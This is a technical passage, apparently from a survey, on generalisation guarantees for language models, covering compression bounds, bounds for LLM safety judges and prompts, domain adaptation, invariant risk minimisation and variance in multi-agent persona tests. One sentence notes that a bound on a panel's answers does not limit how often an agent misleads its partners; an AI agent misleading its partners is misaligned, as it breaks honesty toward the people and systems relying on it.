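Finzi and colleagues described each model by rounding its weights to four bits. With 20 tokens per weight, $C$ is 0.139 whatever the model's size. For GPT-2's vocabulary, $C\ln V$ alone is 1.5 nats, and it doesn't shrink as models and datasets grow in proportion. A description that always uses four bits per weight is no shorter when a larger model has learned something simpler.

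*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by its training process instead of its weights. An older method, prequential coding, records the exact training data, using the model's own predictions to shorten the record. Training on the recorded data rebuilds the model, but the record is long because text is hard to predict even for a good model. Requential coding avoids this by training the model on data it generates itself. It uses two models: a student, which is the model to be described, and a teacher, which trains on real text.

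1. The sender and the receiver start with the same untrained student, training rule and random seed.
2. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches of text. The seed determines the series, so the receiver can generate the same one.
3. The sender uses the teacher to accept one candidate, under a rule that gives the accepted batch the same distribution as text generated by the teacher. Only the candidate's number goes into the code.
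4. Both sides train their copies of the student on the accepted batch, which keeps the copies identical, and return to step 2.

The receiver obtains the trained student without having the teacher or the real text. Sending each number takes about $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ bits, where $Q$ is the teacher's distribution over batches and $P$ is the student's. Suppose the student gives two sentences equal probability, while the teacher gives them probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. Recording which sentence came next would take one bit, but the divergence is only 0.19 bits. If the two distributions are identical, the first candidate suffices, however unpredictable the text is. Each batch also adds an overhead of a few bits, which is negligible for batches of half a million tokens.

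Sending a model this way would be impractical, because finding an acceptable batch means trying about $2^{\mathrm{KL}}$ candidates. The generalisation bound requires only the length of the code, so Qiu and colleagues trained the student on text drawn directly from the teacher and added up the divergences to get that length. This takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. They shortened the code further by averaging the teacher's weights over recent steps, and by occasionally restarting the teacher from the student's weights and training it until it regained its previous loss.

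A July 2026 paper reported the tightest bounds so far for models of up to a billion weights trained on 20 tokens per weight. The bounds improved with model size and were lower than bounds obtained by rounding the weights to four bits, even though the comparison assumed that rounding did no damage. In the five largest models, the number of bits per weight fell as a power of the model's size. If this trend continues beyond the models tested, the margin will eventually shrink to zero.

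For models that predict one character at a time from a set of 96, random guessing gives a loss of 4.56 nats per character. With 2 billion characters of training text, the bound fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. When the amount of text grew along with the model, the margin for the largest model was 0.26 nats, which by the formula above requires less than half a bit per weight. Larger models also needed shorter codes to reach the same loss. When a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was lowest after about one pass, because the code kept growing while the training loss fell more slowly.

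The guarantee applies to the student. For an existing model, a student has to be trained to imitate it, and the bound then covers that student rather than the original model. Like the earlier token-level bound, it averages over the contexts in the training text. It limits next-token loss and doesn't cover whether the model's answers are true or how it behaves as an agent.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

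Developers often train a language model further by having it write answers that a program can check, and making the rewarded answers more likely. The reward is closer to what a user cares about than next-token loss, but the model samples its tokens at random, so its answers to the same problem can receive different rewards.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, handle this by drawing the random numbers first. Adding a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the model's score for each token, then picking the token with the highest total, gives each token the same probability as ordinary sampling. The answer is then a fixed function of the problem, the random numbers and the weights. Since the random numbers don't depend on the weights, they can be treated as part of the case.

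They first trained a teacher, a version of the 4-billion-weight model Qwen3.5-4B, in the usual way. They then trained a student to imitate it by changing only 3,984 numbers, and rounded each of those to one of five levels. For a description of $B$ bits and $m$ training problems, of which they scored a random $m_0=4{,}096$ with $k=64$ answers each, the margin is

$$\Big(1+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt k}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{B\ln2+2\ln B+\ln(3/\delta)}{2m}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2m_0}}.$$

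At 95% confidence this gives:

| Domain | Training problems | Description in bits | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 0.11 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 0.08 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 0.08 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 0.06 |

The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the model's accuracy before this training, so the students had learned something that carries over to new problems from the same collections. Part of the gain may come from learning the required answer format, since the checkers reject answers that don't follow it. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. The bounds don't cover the teachers.

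Testing on 4,096 problems kept out of training would have given a tighter guarantee. Hoeffding's one-sided margin would be 0.02, and it would also apply to the teacher without compression. Unlike the test, the compression bound explains why the accuracy carries over to new problems, by showing that a few thousand bits are enough to describe what the student learned.

To guarantee accuracy on problems from another domain, Zhu and colleagues need labelled examples from that domain. Their theorem then amounts to Hoeffding's inequality for a model fixed in advance. They tested each student on the other three domains, and in nine of the twelve combinations the guaranteed accuracy was above the original model's accuracy. The student trained on mathematics did best, with a guarantee on general knowledge 25.9 points above the original model's accuracy, but the student trained on database queries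 did not get better at mathematics. No one could have predicted either result from the training bound alone.

### Language-model judges

Developers also use language models as judges, for example to decide whether another model's response is safe to show a user. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) bound a judge's error rate on such decisions. They adapted five existing safety models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights each, to the labels of four benchmarks.

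LoRA, the standard way to adapt a model, adds a product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. Describing these changes took hundreds of thousands of bits or more, and all the bounds were vacuous, even with 300,567 examples. Lamb and colleagues therefore used a much more restricted method. In its smallest version, one number determines the change to each layer. With two bits per number and one shared 16-bit scale, the changes to a 32-layer model take 80 bits, plus a few for the seed and the choice of settings. Giving each layer its own scale would raise the 80 bits to 576.

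On the smallest benchmark, with 792 examples, the bounds on the error rate were between 0.360 and 0.395, compared with test errors between 0.143 and 0.204. On the largest, the bounds were between 0.169 and 0.226 and the test errors between 0.162 and 0.213. The restriction used to obtain the guarantee raised the judge's test error on the largest benchmark by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points compared with LoRA.

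Lamb and colleagues also compared their bounds with bounds from held-out tests. With only a few examples held out, the compression bound is tighter, by up to 0.27 on the smallest benchmark. But on the two small benchmarks, holding out about 10% of the examples gave an equally tight bound, and on the smallest that is only about 80 examples. Compression bounds are therefore most useful when labels are so scarce that even those 80 examples are needed for training.

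The guarantee holds for a fixed source of responses, so it no longer applies if the developer changes the model that writes them, its instructions, its sampling settings or the mix of user requests. A judge that monitors the three-agent panel would need a new guarantee whenever the developer rewrites the Auditor's persona. The original safety model must also be independent of the labelled sample, which is hard to check if the sample comes from a public benchmark that may have been in the model's training data.

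### Prompts as the hypothesis class

When a developer changes only a model's instructions, the weights stay fixed and the hypothesis class is the set of possible prompts. A prompt is much shorter than a description of the weights. The Occam bound requires a prior probability for every prompt, which a language model can supply because it assigns a probability to any text. Natural sentences get a higher prior probability than strings of random characters.

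In 2023, Victor Akinwande and colleagues used such a prior to compute bounds for prompts to CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with text. The bounds were often within a few percentage points of the test error. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, point out that these bounds needed a lot of data, such as about 10,000 images, while many people tune a prompt on a few hundred examples or fewer. They tried to make the bound useful for small samples by choosing a better prior.

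The task was to decide whether online comments from the ETHOS dataset contain hate speech, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The prior was the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt given an introductory text. One introduction was empty and another described the task in a sentence. A search program proposed and edited prompts for 200 steps to either maximise accuracy or minimise the bound. The bounds below hold with 90% confidence and are all calculated for 160 examples.

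| Prompt | Introduction | Log-probability in nats | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Does this input contain hate speech?" | empty | −39.6 | 0.200 | 0.145 | 0.818 |
| The same prompt | task description | −26.9 | 0.175 | 0.145 | 0.644 |
| Long prompt tuned for accuracy | task description | −83.3 | 0.087 | 0.141 | 0.953 |
| "Is this hate speech?", tuned for the bound | task description | −17.4 | 0.131 | 0.112 | 0.468 |

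Describing the task made the handwritten prompt about 300,000 times more probable and lowered its bound considerably. The long prompt had the lowest training error, but its test error was no lower than that of the short prompt below it. This fits the idea that unlikely prompts overfit, although the confidence intervals of all the test errors overlap.

The best bound, 0.468, is barely better than a coin toss, and Madras and colleagues say it isn't low enough to be useful. The calculation also has a small error. The inequality they state gives 0.61 for this prompt, because its last term has a factor of 2 that the reported figures omit. The 0.468 bound is still valid, since the sharper inequality that Lamb and colleagues use for judges gives about 0.37. A held-out test on 160 examples would have a margin of only 0.085.

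They also tuned the introduction itself, using prompts from an earlier search. This gave the lowest test error, 0.104, but a bound of 0.587. Such a bound is valid only if the earlier search used different examples.

### The cost of choosing a persona

A persona is a prompt, so the same calculation applies when a developer uses test results to choose one. With 1,000 independent cases and 95% confidence, a persona of prior weight $p$ has a margin of

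$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/p)+\ln 20}{2000}}.$$

The margin is 0.051 for a choice among ten listed personas with equal weights, where $\ln(1/p)=\ln 10\approx2.3$. It is 0.147 for a free-form prompt with a log-probability of −40 nats, which is about the log-probability of the handwritten hate-speech question without an introduction.

| What the developer chose using the 1,000 cases | $\ln(1/p)$ | Margin |
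|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the persona was fixed in advance | 0 | 0.039 |
| One of 10 listed personas | 2.3 | 0.051 |
| One of 1,000 listed trios | 6.9 | 0.070 |
| One free-form prompt at −40 nats | 40 | 0.147 |
| Three free-form prompts at −40 nats each | 120 | 0.248 |
| One persona of 400 characters at one bit per character | 277 | 0.374 |

The last row assumes that a language model can encode ordinary prose at about one bit per character. With the language model as the prior, a persona of this length needs about 3,500 questions for a margin of 0.2, compared with about 28,000 at eight bits per character.

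The free-form margins hold for every prompt at once, so the developer can read the mistakes, rewrite the persona and retest it on the same cases as often as they like, as long as they fixed the prior beforehand.

As with the 1,000 trios, splitting the cases often gives a smaller margin. If the developer chooses the persona on 500 of them and tests it on the other 500, the margin is 0.055, however long the persona is. This is about the same as the margin for ten listed personas and much smaller than the margin for a free-form prompt. The two methods give equal margins at 20 listed personas.

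With either method, the margin covers only new questions to the same agents, so a persona prompt that fits one game may fail in others. The bound also covers only what the loss measures. If the loss is the error rate of the panel's final answers, the bound doesn't limit how often an agent misleads its partners before they reach an answer.

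## Theorems for new distributions, new personas and new questions

A theorem can extend a guarantee beyond the sampled population if it assumes that the new population resembles the old one in some measurable way, or that both are random draws from a larger collection of populations.

### A bound for a changed population

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter that learns from the email of current users and then has to work for a new one. A domain, in their terms, is a distribution of inputs together with a rule that labels them. The source domain supplies the labelled examples, and the target domain is where the classifier will be used. For yes/no rules from a fixed class, every rule $f$ satisfies

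$$R_T(f)\le R_S(f)+\tfrac12 d(S,T)+\lambda,$$

where $R_S$ and $R_T$ are the risks in the source and the target.

The second term is half of a divergence between the two populations of inputs. It equals the largest difference between them in how often two rules from the class disagree:

$$\tfrac12 d(S,T)=\max_{f,f'}\big|P_S(f\neq f')-P_T(f\neq f')\big|.$$

The last term, $\lambda$, is the best joint error, which is the smallest sum of source risk and target risk for any single rule in the class.

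To prove the bound, let $f^*$ be the rule with the lowest joint error. If $f$ is wrong on a target case, then either $f^*$ is wrong too or the two rules disagree, so $R_T(f)\le R_T(f^*)+P_T(f\neq f^*)$. The rate of disagreement in the source differs from the rate in the target by at most $\frac12 d$. In the source, the rules can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most $R_S(f)+R_S(f^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the result.

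For example, the rule "forecast rain when the pressure is below $t$" might be developed in one town and used in another. Two thresholds give different forecasts on the days when the pressure lies between them, so half the divergence is the largest difference, over all pressure ranges, between the two towns' shares of days in that range. If pressures spread evenly from 980 to 1,030 hectopascals in the first town and from 990 to 1,040 in the second, half the divergence is 0.2, because a fifth of the first town's days are below 990 and none of the second's are. If the rule is wrong on 15% of days in the first town, and some other threshold is wrong on 5% of days in each town, the rule's error rate in the second town is at most $0.15+0.20+0.10=0.45$.

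We can estimate the source risk from labelled source cases, with the usual margins. We can estimate the divergence from unlabelled inputs by mixing those from both domains and looking for the classifier that best tells the domains apart. Each candidate classifier marks the cases where two particular rules from the original class disagree. Half the divergence is 1 minus the sum of the best classifier's error rates on the two domains. If it misplaces 40% of the cases from each domain, half the divergence is 0.2, and if it makes no mistakes, it is 1.

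This estimate has its own sampling error. For a class of VC dimension $h$ and $m$ unlabelled cases from each domain, Ben-David and colleagues allow

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2h\ln(2m)+\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}.$$

With 10,000 days from each town and 95% confidence, this is 0.19 for the pressure rule and 0.60 for the weather rule with ten weights and a threshold. Finding the best classifier is also computationally intractable for most classes, and if the search misses it, the populations look more alike than they are.

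The best joint error includes a target risk, so we can't estimate it without labels from the target. In practice people assume it is small, as it would be if the old and new users agreed on what counts as spam.

If the new user has marked a few messages, the filter can also use these target labels by minimising a weighted average of its errors, with weight $\alpha$ on the user's own messages and $1-\alpha$ on everyone else's. This average differs from the target risk by at most $(1-\alpha)(\frac12 d+\lambda)$. A larger $\alpha$ lowers this bound but makes the filter depend more on a small sample. In experiments on classifying the sentiment of text, Ben-David and colleagues got better results with intermediate weights than with one domain alone or with equal weight on every example.

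The bound is of little use for the three-agent panel if the developer moves it from school mathematics to medicine. Almost any classifier can tell the two kinds of question apart, and a class rich enough to include all the panels the developer might build probably includes two panels that agree on mathematics and disagree on medicine. Half the divergence is then close to 1, which makes the bound vacuous.

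### Limits without target labels

A common assumption is covariate shift, where the inputs change but the correct label for any given input (or its probability) stays the same. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that this assumption is not strong enough to replace any of the other conditions.

In their simplest example, all inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. The source consists of the odd hundredths (0.01, 0.03 and so on), all labelled "no", and the target consists of the even hundredths, all labelled "yes". Covariate shift holds because no number occurs in both. The populations are nearly identical by the measure above, since no interval's share of points differs by more than 4 percentage points. A threshold rule can fit either domain perfectly, but a learner that fits the source will answer "no" everywhere and be wrong on almost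 every target case. This happens because $\lambda$ is close to 1, which the learner cannot detect from its data.

The general proof uses two target labellings that are exact opposites. Both agree with the source labels, and a learner receives the same labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases under either one. The error rates of any rule it returns add up to 1 across the two labellings, so at least one of them is a half or more. Therefore, for every learner and every sample size, there is a labelling under which the learner's error rate is at least one half with probability at least one half. This proof works when the populations are close but $\lambda$ is large, and a similar construction works when $\lambda$ is small but the populations are far apart. If both are small, the bound already guarantees success, so the covariate shift assumption isn't needed.

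One popular remedy gives more weight to the source cases that resemble the target. This can greatly reduce or greatly increase the error, and it may be impossible to tell which from the data. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the label is "yes" except between 0.7 and 0.9, while all target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. The permitted rules predict "yes" below a threshold and "no" above it. Without reweighting, the best threshold is 0.7, which gives "no" for the whole target. Reweighting moves the threshold to 1, which gives "yes" instead. This cuts the target error from 100% to zero if the target labels are all "yes", but raises it from zero to 100% if they are all "no".

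Very large samples can make up for some of this. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of cases a learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But in some settings most of those cases can be unlabelled and come from the target, where they are often easy to collect.

Another approach is to transform the inputs until the source and the target look the same, then train a classifier on the result. This makes the second term of the bound small and keeps the first small, but it can raise the third. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the source inputs lie between −1 and 0, the target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the correct answer is "yes" exactly between −0.5 and 1.5. A rule that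 uses this interval is right in both domains. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes both populations uniform between 0 and 1. The source label is then "yes" in the upper half and the target label is "yes" in the lower half, so every rule's two error rates add up to 1, and reducing the source error increases the target error. The transformation has raised the best joint error from 0 to 1.

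### Invariant risk minimisation

Often the target isn't known in advance, so there are no unlabelled cases from it either. Researchers call this problem domain generalisation. The usual approach is to train on several source domains, or environments, and look for something that stays the same in all of them.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training pictures stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so the classifier learns the colour of the ground and fails on cows at the beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures are on grass and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that grass is unreliable evidence. The standard practice of shuffling the two sets of pictures together hides this difference.

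They also give a numerical example. A quantity $Y$ is the sum of its cause $X_1$ and some noise, each with variance $s$, and $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$, equal to $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction of $Y$ from both is

$$\frac{X_1+s\,X_2}{1+s}.$$

The weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ are 0.09 and 0.91 in an environment with $s=10$, and 0.05 and 0.95 in one with $s=20$. Pooling the two environments also puts most of the weight on $X_2$, the effect. Predictions made with any of these weights are useless in a third environment, where something else sets $X_2$ to a million. If we predict from $X_1$ alone, its weight is 1 in all three environments, and the predictions remain as good as the noise allows.

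Invariant risk minimisation turns this into a training objective. A representation $\Phi$ computes features from the input, and a final predictor $w$ acts on those features. We minimise the total risk over the training environments,

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi),$$

on the condition that the same $w$ is the best possible final predictor for $\Phi$ in every environment. The condition excludes features such as grass, whose relation to the label changes. It is hard to enforce exactly, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a practical version called IRMv1. It treats $\Phi$ as the whole predictor, multiplies its output by a number $w$, and adds a penalty for each environment where changing $w$ from 1 would reduce the risk:

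$$\min_{\Phi}\sum_e\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\kappa\,\big\|\nabla_{w}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\|^2\Big].$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the numerical example, the predictor that is best for $s=10$ would do slightly better for $s=20$ if we multiplied its output by 1.02, so its penalty is positive, while the penalty for predicting from $X_1$ alone is zero.

Invariant risk minimisation doesn't reliably achieve its aim. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label, while $d_e$ environmental features have a relation to it that varies between environments. They assumed unlimited data from every environment. If the inputs are a linear mixture of the features, the method finds the right predictor when there are more than $d_e$ environments. With $d_e$ or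 fewer, its solution relies on the environmental features. A background that varies in 50 ways would therefore require 51 training environments, far more than most datasets have. If the mixture is nonlinear, some predictors satisfy the penalised objective almost perfectly and match the right predictor on the training environments, but behave like ordinary empirical risk minimisation in environments that are different enough. If a test environment reverses the varying relations, almost all of such a predictor's answers are wrong.

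*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that IRMv1 can also miss natural invariances, even in very simple problems close to the motivating examples, and can then generalise worse than plain empirical risk minimisation. According to *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025), IRMv1 tends to overfit to spurious features when there are few training environments. *DivIL* (2025) describes how invariance constraints like this one can also discard features that are stable and useful.

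*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) is the most extensive experimental comparison. They tested nine training methods, including invariant risk minimisation, on seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs and sketches. They held out one domain at a time and trained on the others. They tried 20 random choices of training settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Plain empirical risk minimisation did as well as the specialised methods on every dataset. It beat the best published results on four datasets by 0.8 to 2 percentage points, but part of that difference is probably because they used a larger network than most earlier work.

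Results on a held-out domain also depend on which domain is held out. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) instead constructs the worst target domain consistent with the source data and a given causal diagram. Invariant risk minimisation did much worse on this test than in earlier reports based on one held-out domain.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that choosing a method's training settings is itself a learning problem, and that using the test domain to choose them isn't valid. One alternative is to hold out each training domain in turn and choose the settings with the best average result on the held-out domains. This makes sense if the training and test domains come from the same distribution over domains.

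### Domains as a random sample

In 2000 Jonathan Baxter published a model of learning with two levels of sampling. The learner receives several tasks drawn from a distribution over tasks, and examples drawn from each task. It uses all the examples to choose a hypothesis class that will also suit new tasks from the same distribution. This can fail if there are too few examples of each task to give reliable estimates for the observed tasks, or if there are so few tasks that a class that suits them may not suit new ones. Baxter proved that with more tasks, the learner needs fewer examples of each, because all the tasks help to determine what they have in common. But no number of examples from a single task can make up for the lack of other tasks.

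Gilles Blanchard, Gyemin Lee and Clayton Scott applied the same kind of sampling to domain generalisation in 2011. Their predictor receives an unlabelled sample from the new domain along with each input, so it can adjust to that domain. They used it to sort blood cells, where each patient is a domain and the measurements shift between patients.

Treating domains as a sample also gives a way to forecast how well an existing method will do in the next one. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, start with data from $n$ domains. They train the method on $r$ of them, measure its error on one of the others, and repeat this for every possible choice. If $\bar e_\tau$ is the value that a fraction $\tau$ of these errors do not exceed, the error $e_{\text{new}}$ in a new domain, after training on $r$ of the old ones picked at random, satisfies

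$$P(e_{\text{new}}\le\bar e_\tau)\ge\tau\,\frac{n-r}{n+1}.$$

For $r=1$, the proof is a count of cells in a table. The table has a row for each of the $n+1$ domains, including the new one, as a training domain, and a column for each as a test domain. It has $(n+1)n$ off-diagonal cells. The domains are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order, so the error we want to forecast is equally likely to be in any of these cells. A fraction $(n-1)/(n+1)$ of them, or $n(n-1)$ cells, involve only old domains. At least a fraction $\tau$ of those $n(n-1)$ cells hold errors no larger than $\bar e_\tau$. Multiplying the two fractions gives the result.

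Andrews and colleagues applied this to predictions of how people value lotteries, such as an even chance of \$10 or nothing. Each person states the certain payment they consider just as good. The 44 domains are groups of subjects from 14 experimental papers. Two of the methods are economic models. Expected utility theory has one adjustable parameter here, and cumulative prospect theory has four, which allow for people misjudging probabilities and treating losses differently from gains. The other two are flexible machine-learning algorithms, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a kernel regression.

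When training and test data came from the same domain, both flexible algorithms had lower errors than both economic models in 38 of the 44 domains. The advantage was small, with prospect theory's error averaging 1.06 times that of the random forest. When training and test data came from different domains, each error was divided by a proxy for the lowest error achievable in the test domain. With $n=44$, $r=1$ and $\tau=0.95$, the formula gives 81% forecast intervals, which were 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The economic models were much less likely to fail badly in a new domain.

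The flexible algorithms did worse when the lotteries themselves changed. Suppose a method learns only that people value an even chance of \$10 or nothing at \$3, and must then predict the value of a lottery that pays \$20 with probability 0.1 and \$10 otherwise. Expected utility theory predicts just under \$11, while a decision tree with one training example predicts \$3 again. The random forest was at its worst after training on one of three domains in which the prizes never varied. Flexibility alone doesn't explain these errors. When Andrews and colleagues used as domains only the 30 countries from one study, where subjects valued almost exactly the same lotteries, the intervals for the raw error were nearly identical for all methods.

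Liang (2025) argues in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that moderate accuracy in many domains can be worth more than very high accuracy in a single one. The lottery results are also a reason not to choose between two panel designs by their scores in familiar settings when the chosen design will be used in new ones.

The definition of a domain determines what the interval applies to. If each group of subjects is a domain, the interval applies to another group like these, and 30 of the 44 groups came from one paper. If each paper is a domain, it applies to another paper, with its own lotteries and procedures. The flexible methods also transferred worse in a second analysis that treated the 14 papers as domains. For personas, the interval could apply to another persona by the same team or, if each team is a domain, to a persona by another team. If one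 team wrote all the personas, there is only one domain under the second definition.

The new domain may also come from a somewhat different distribution than the old ones. Andrews and colleagues' guarantee applies in this case only if we can limit how much more or less likely any domain has become. If the limit is a factor of two either way, the probability guaranteed for the upper end of the interval falls from 91% to 85%, and the upper end has to rise to allow for the worst such change.

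### Crossed samples of personas and questions

A test in which every persona answers every question samples both personas and questions. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark called the mistake of ignoring one of the two samples the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". If 50 people read ten nouns faster than ten verbs, a standard analysis treats the people as a sample and the words as fixed, so the result extends only to other people reading the same twenty words. Psychologists nevertheless drew conclusions about nouns and verbs in general, and Clark argued that their tests should treat both people and words as samples.

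Tests of language models often make the opposite choice. Miller's error bars treat the questions as a sample and the system, including its prompt, as fixed. To cover new personas as well, let $Y_{pqr}$ be the loss when persona $p$ answers question $q$ for the $r$-th time, and write it as

$$Y_{pqr}=\mu+a_p+b_q+c_{pq}+e_{pqr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average loss over all personas and questions in the population. The term $a_p$ measures how much worse or better persona $p$ is than average, and $b_q$ measures how much harder or easier question $q$ is. The term $c_{pq}$ captures the extra difficulty of some questions for some personas, and $e_{pqr}$ is the noise from one run to the next. The last four terms have mean zero and are uncorrelated, with standard deviations $\sigma_P$, $\sigma_Q$, $\sigma_{PQ}$ and $\sigma_e$.

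Now average over $P$ personas, $Q$ questions and $R$ repeats. The sample contains only $P$ different values of $a_p$, however many questions each persona answers, so their average has variance $\sigma_P^2/P$. There are $Q$ values of $b_q$, $PQ$ values of $c_{pq}$ and $PQR$ values of $e_{pqr}$. The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y)=\frac{\sigma_P^2}{P}+\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{Q}+\frac{\sigma_{PQ}^2}{PQ}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{PQR}.$$

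As an example, a developer draws ten personas for the Auditor's seat from a long list, keeps the other two agents unchanged, and has each version of the panel answer 200 questions five times. Let the four standard deviations be 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, which fits a panel with an error rate of about 24%. The variance is

$$0.001+0.0002+0.00002+0.000009=0.001229,$$

and its square root, the standard error, is 0.035. If the developer treats all 10,000 runs as independent, the variance is $0.18/10{,}000$ and the standard error comes out as 0.004, about eight times too small. The developer would report an error rate of 24% plus or minus 0.8 percentage points, when the margin should be about 7 points.

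The right standard error depends on what the developer wants to claim. A term drops out if its source of variation will be the same next time:

| Claim about the average error rate | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Same ten personas and 200 questions, new runs | 0.003 |
| Same personas, new questions | 0.015 |
| New personas, same questions | 0.032 |
| New personas and new questions | 0.035 |

More runs help much only if they reduce the largest term. Doubling the number of repeats leaves the standard error at 0.035, doubling the number of questions lowers it to 0.033, and doubling the number of personas lowers it to 0.027. The developer could also keep to 10,000 runs and have 50 personas each answer 200 questions once. The standard error would then be 0.020, the lowest possible for that many runs with these standard deviations.

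The developer has to estimate the standard deviations from the same test. The differences between repeats of the same persona and question give $\sigma_e$, and the spread of the persona averages gives $\sigma_P$ after a small correction for the other terms. Ten personas give only a rough estimate of $\sigma_P$. If persona averages are normally distributed and their observed spread is 0.10, a 95% interval for the true spread runs from about 0.07 to 0.18, so the margin of 7 points is also uncertain.

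The formula also works for comparing two panel designs on the same personas and questions. The developer subtracts one design's loss from the other's for each persona and question, and applies the formula to the differences. A persona that is equally bad in both designs adds nothing to the variance, so the estimated difference can be more precise than the estimate of either error rate.

If the developer also wants to cover new partners for the Auditor, the partners become a third sample, which adds a variance term for the partners and further terms for how they combine with personas and questions. The developer can't estimate these terms from a single pair of partners.

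All of this assumes that the personas and questions are drawn at random from defined populations. Benjamin Manning and John Horton did this for games by sampling from a large set fixed in advance. Ten personas written by one person are likely to resemble one another more than the personas users will write, which makes the estimate of $\sigma_P$ too small.

### A guarantee for one new persona

Testing more personas makes the average error rate more precise but doesn't make the personas more alike, so even a very precise average doesn't guarantee the error rate for the next persona. If the average is 24% and $\sigma_P$ is 0.1, a persona has an error rate of 34% if it is one standard deviation worse than average, and 44% if it is two standard deviations worse.

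Exchangeability gives a guarantee for a single new persona without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. Suppose the developer has tested 19 personas on the same questions and the worst had an error rate of 40%. If the next persona comes from the same source, all 20 are exchangeable, and each is equally likely to be the worst. The probability that the new persona's error rate on these questions exceeds 40% is therefore at most 1/20, and ties can make it smaller. This is the forecast interval of Andrews and colleagues without any training domains, since setting $r=0$, $n=19$ and $\tau=1$ in their formula gives 19/20.

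The probability that the next persona's measured error rate exceeds the highest among $n$ tested personas is at most $1/(n+1)$. This bound is 1/11 for ten personas, and lowering it to 1% requires 99. It doesn't depend on the number of questions, because it applies to the error rate measured on the chosen questions. To bound the persona's risk on new questions, the developer must also account for the sampling of questions, for example with Hoeffding's margin.

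The probability of 1/20 is an average over possible sets of 19 personas. If a developer happens to draw 19 good ones, the maximum will be low, and the next persona may exceed it with a probability well above 1/20. If the draws are independent, the developer can be 95% confident that the probability for the 19 personas drawn is at most 15%. To be 95% confident that it is at most 5%, the developer has to test 59 personas.

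The guarantee also covers only one new persona. If 100 new personas go into use after a test of 19, the probability that at least one does worse than all 19 is 100/119, or 84%, because the worst of the 119 is equally likely to be any of them. If the developer revises the prompts to suit the 19 tested personas, or users write new personas to get around the Auditor's checks, the old and new personas are no longer exchangeable and the limit of 1/20 doesn't apply.

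## Theorems for systems of interacting agents

If we test a finished panel of agents as a whole, Hoeffding's inequality applies whatever the agents write to one another. But people often test one agent and use the result to predict how a group will behave, or count every agent in a simulated population as a separate observation. Neither inference is generally valid when the agents interact.

### The run as the unit of independence

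When the three-agent panel answers a question and then revises its answers twice, it writes nine messages. A test on 400 questions therefore produces 3,600 messages, but only 400 independent draws, because a bad argument in the first round can affect all six later messages. Treating every message as independent would wrongly shrink Hoeffding's margin from 0.068 to 0.023. If the agents also remember earlier questions, the whole test is a single draw.

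Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect, $1+\rho(n-1)$, as *GYROval* explains. Here $n$ is the number of observations in a group and $\rho$ is the correlation between two observations in the same group. Dividing the total number of observations by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent observations.

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, estimated the design effect for eight copies of one language model. Half received one private briefing and half received another, and they then discussed a budget in pairs for 30 rounds. Before and after the discussions, each copy answered a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. The correlation between copies in the same run was as high as 0.13, which gives a design effect of about 1.9, so the eight copies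 provided about as much information as four independent ones. At the same correlation, 100 agents would provide only about as much as seven.

The estimated correlation was slightly negative in other conditions, and all of these estimates are rough because each condition had at most eight runs. Zheng and colleagues recommend treating each run as one observation, which avoids estimating $\rho$.

They also found that discussion changed the questionnaire answers, but this change doesn't by itself make the copies dependent. Copies that wrote the same number of texts while working by themselves showed about three quarters of the effect, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

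### Games known only through simulation

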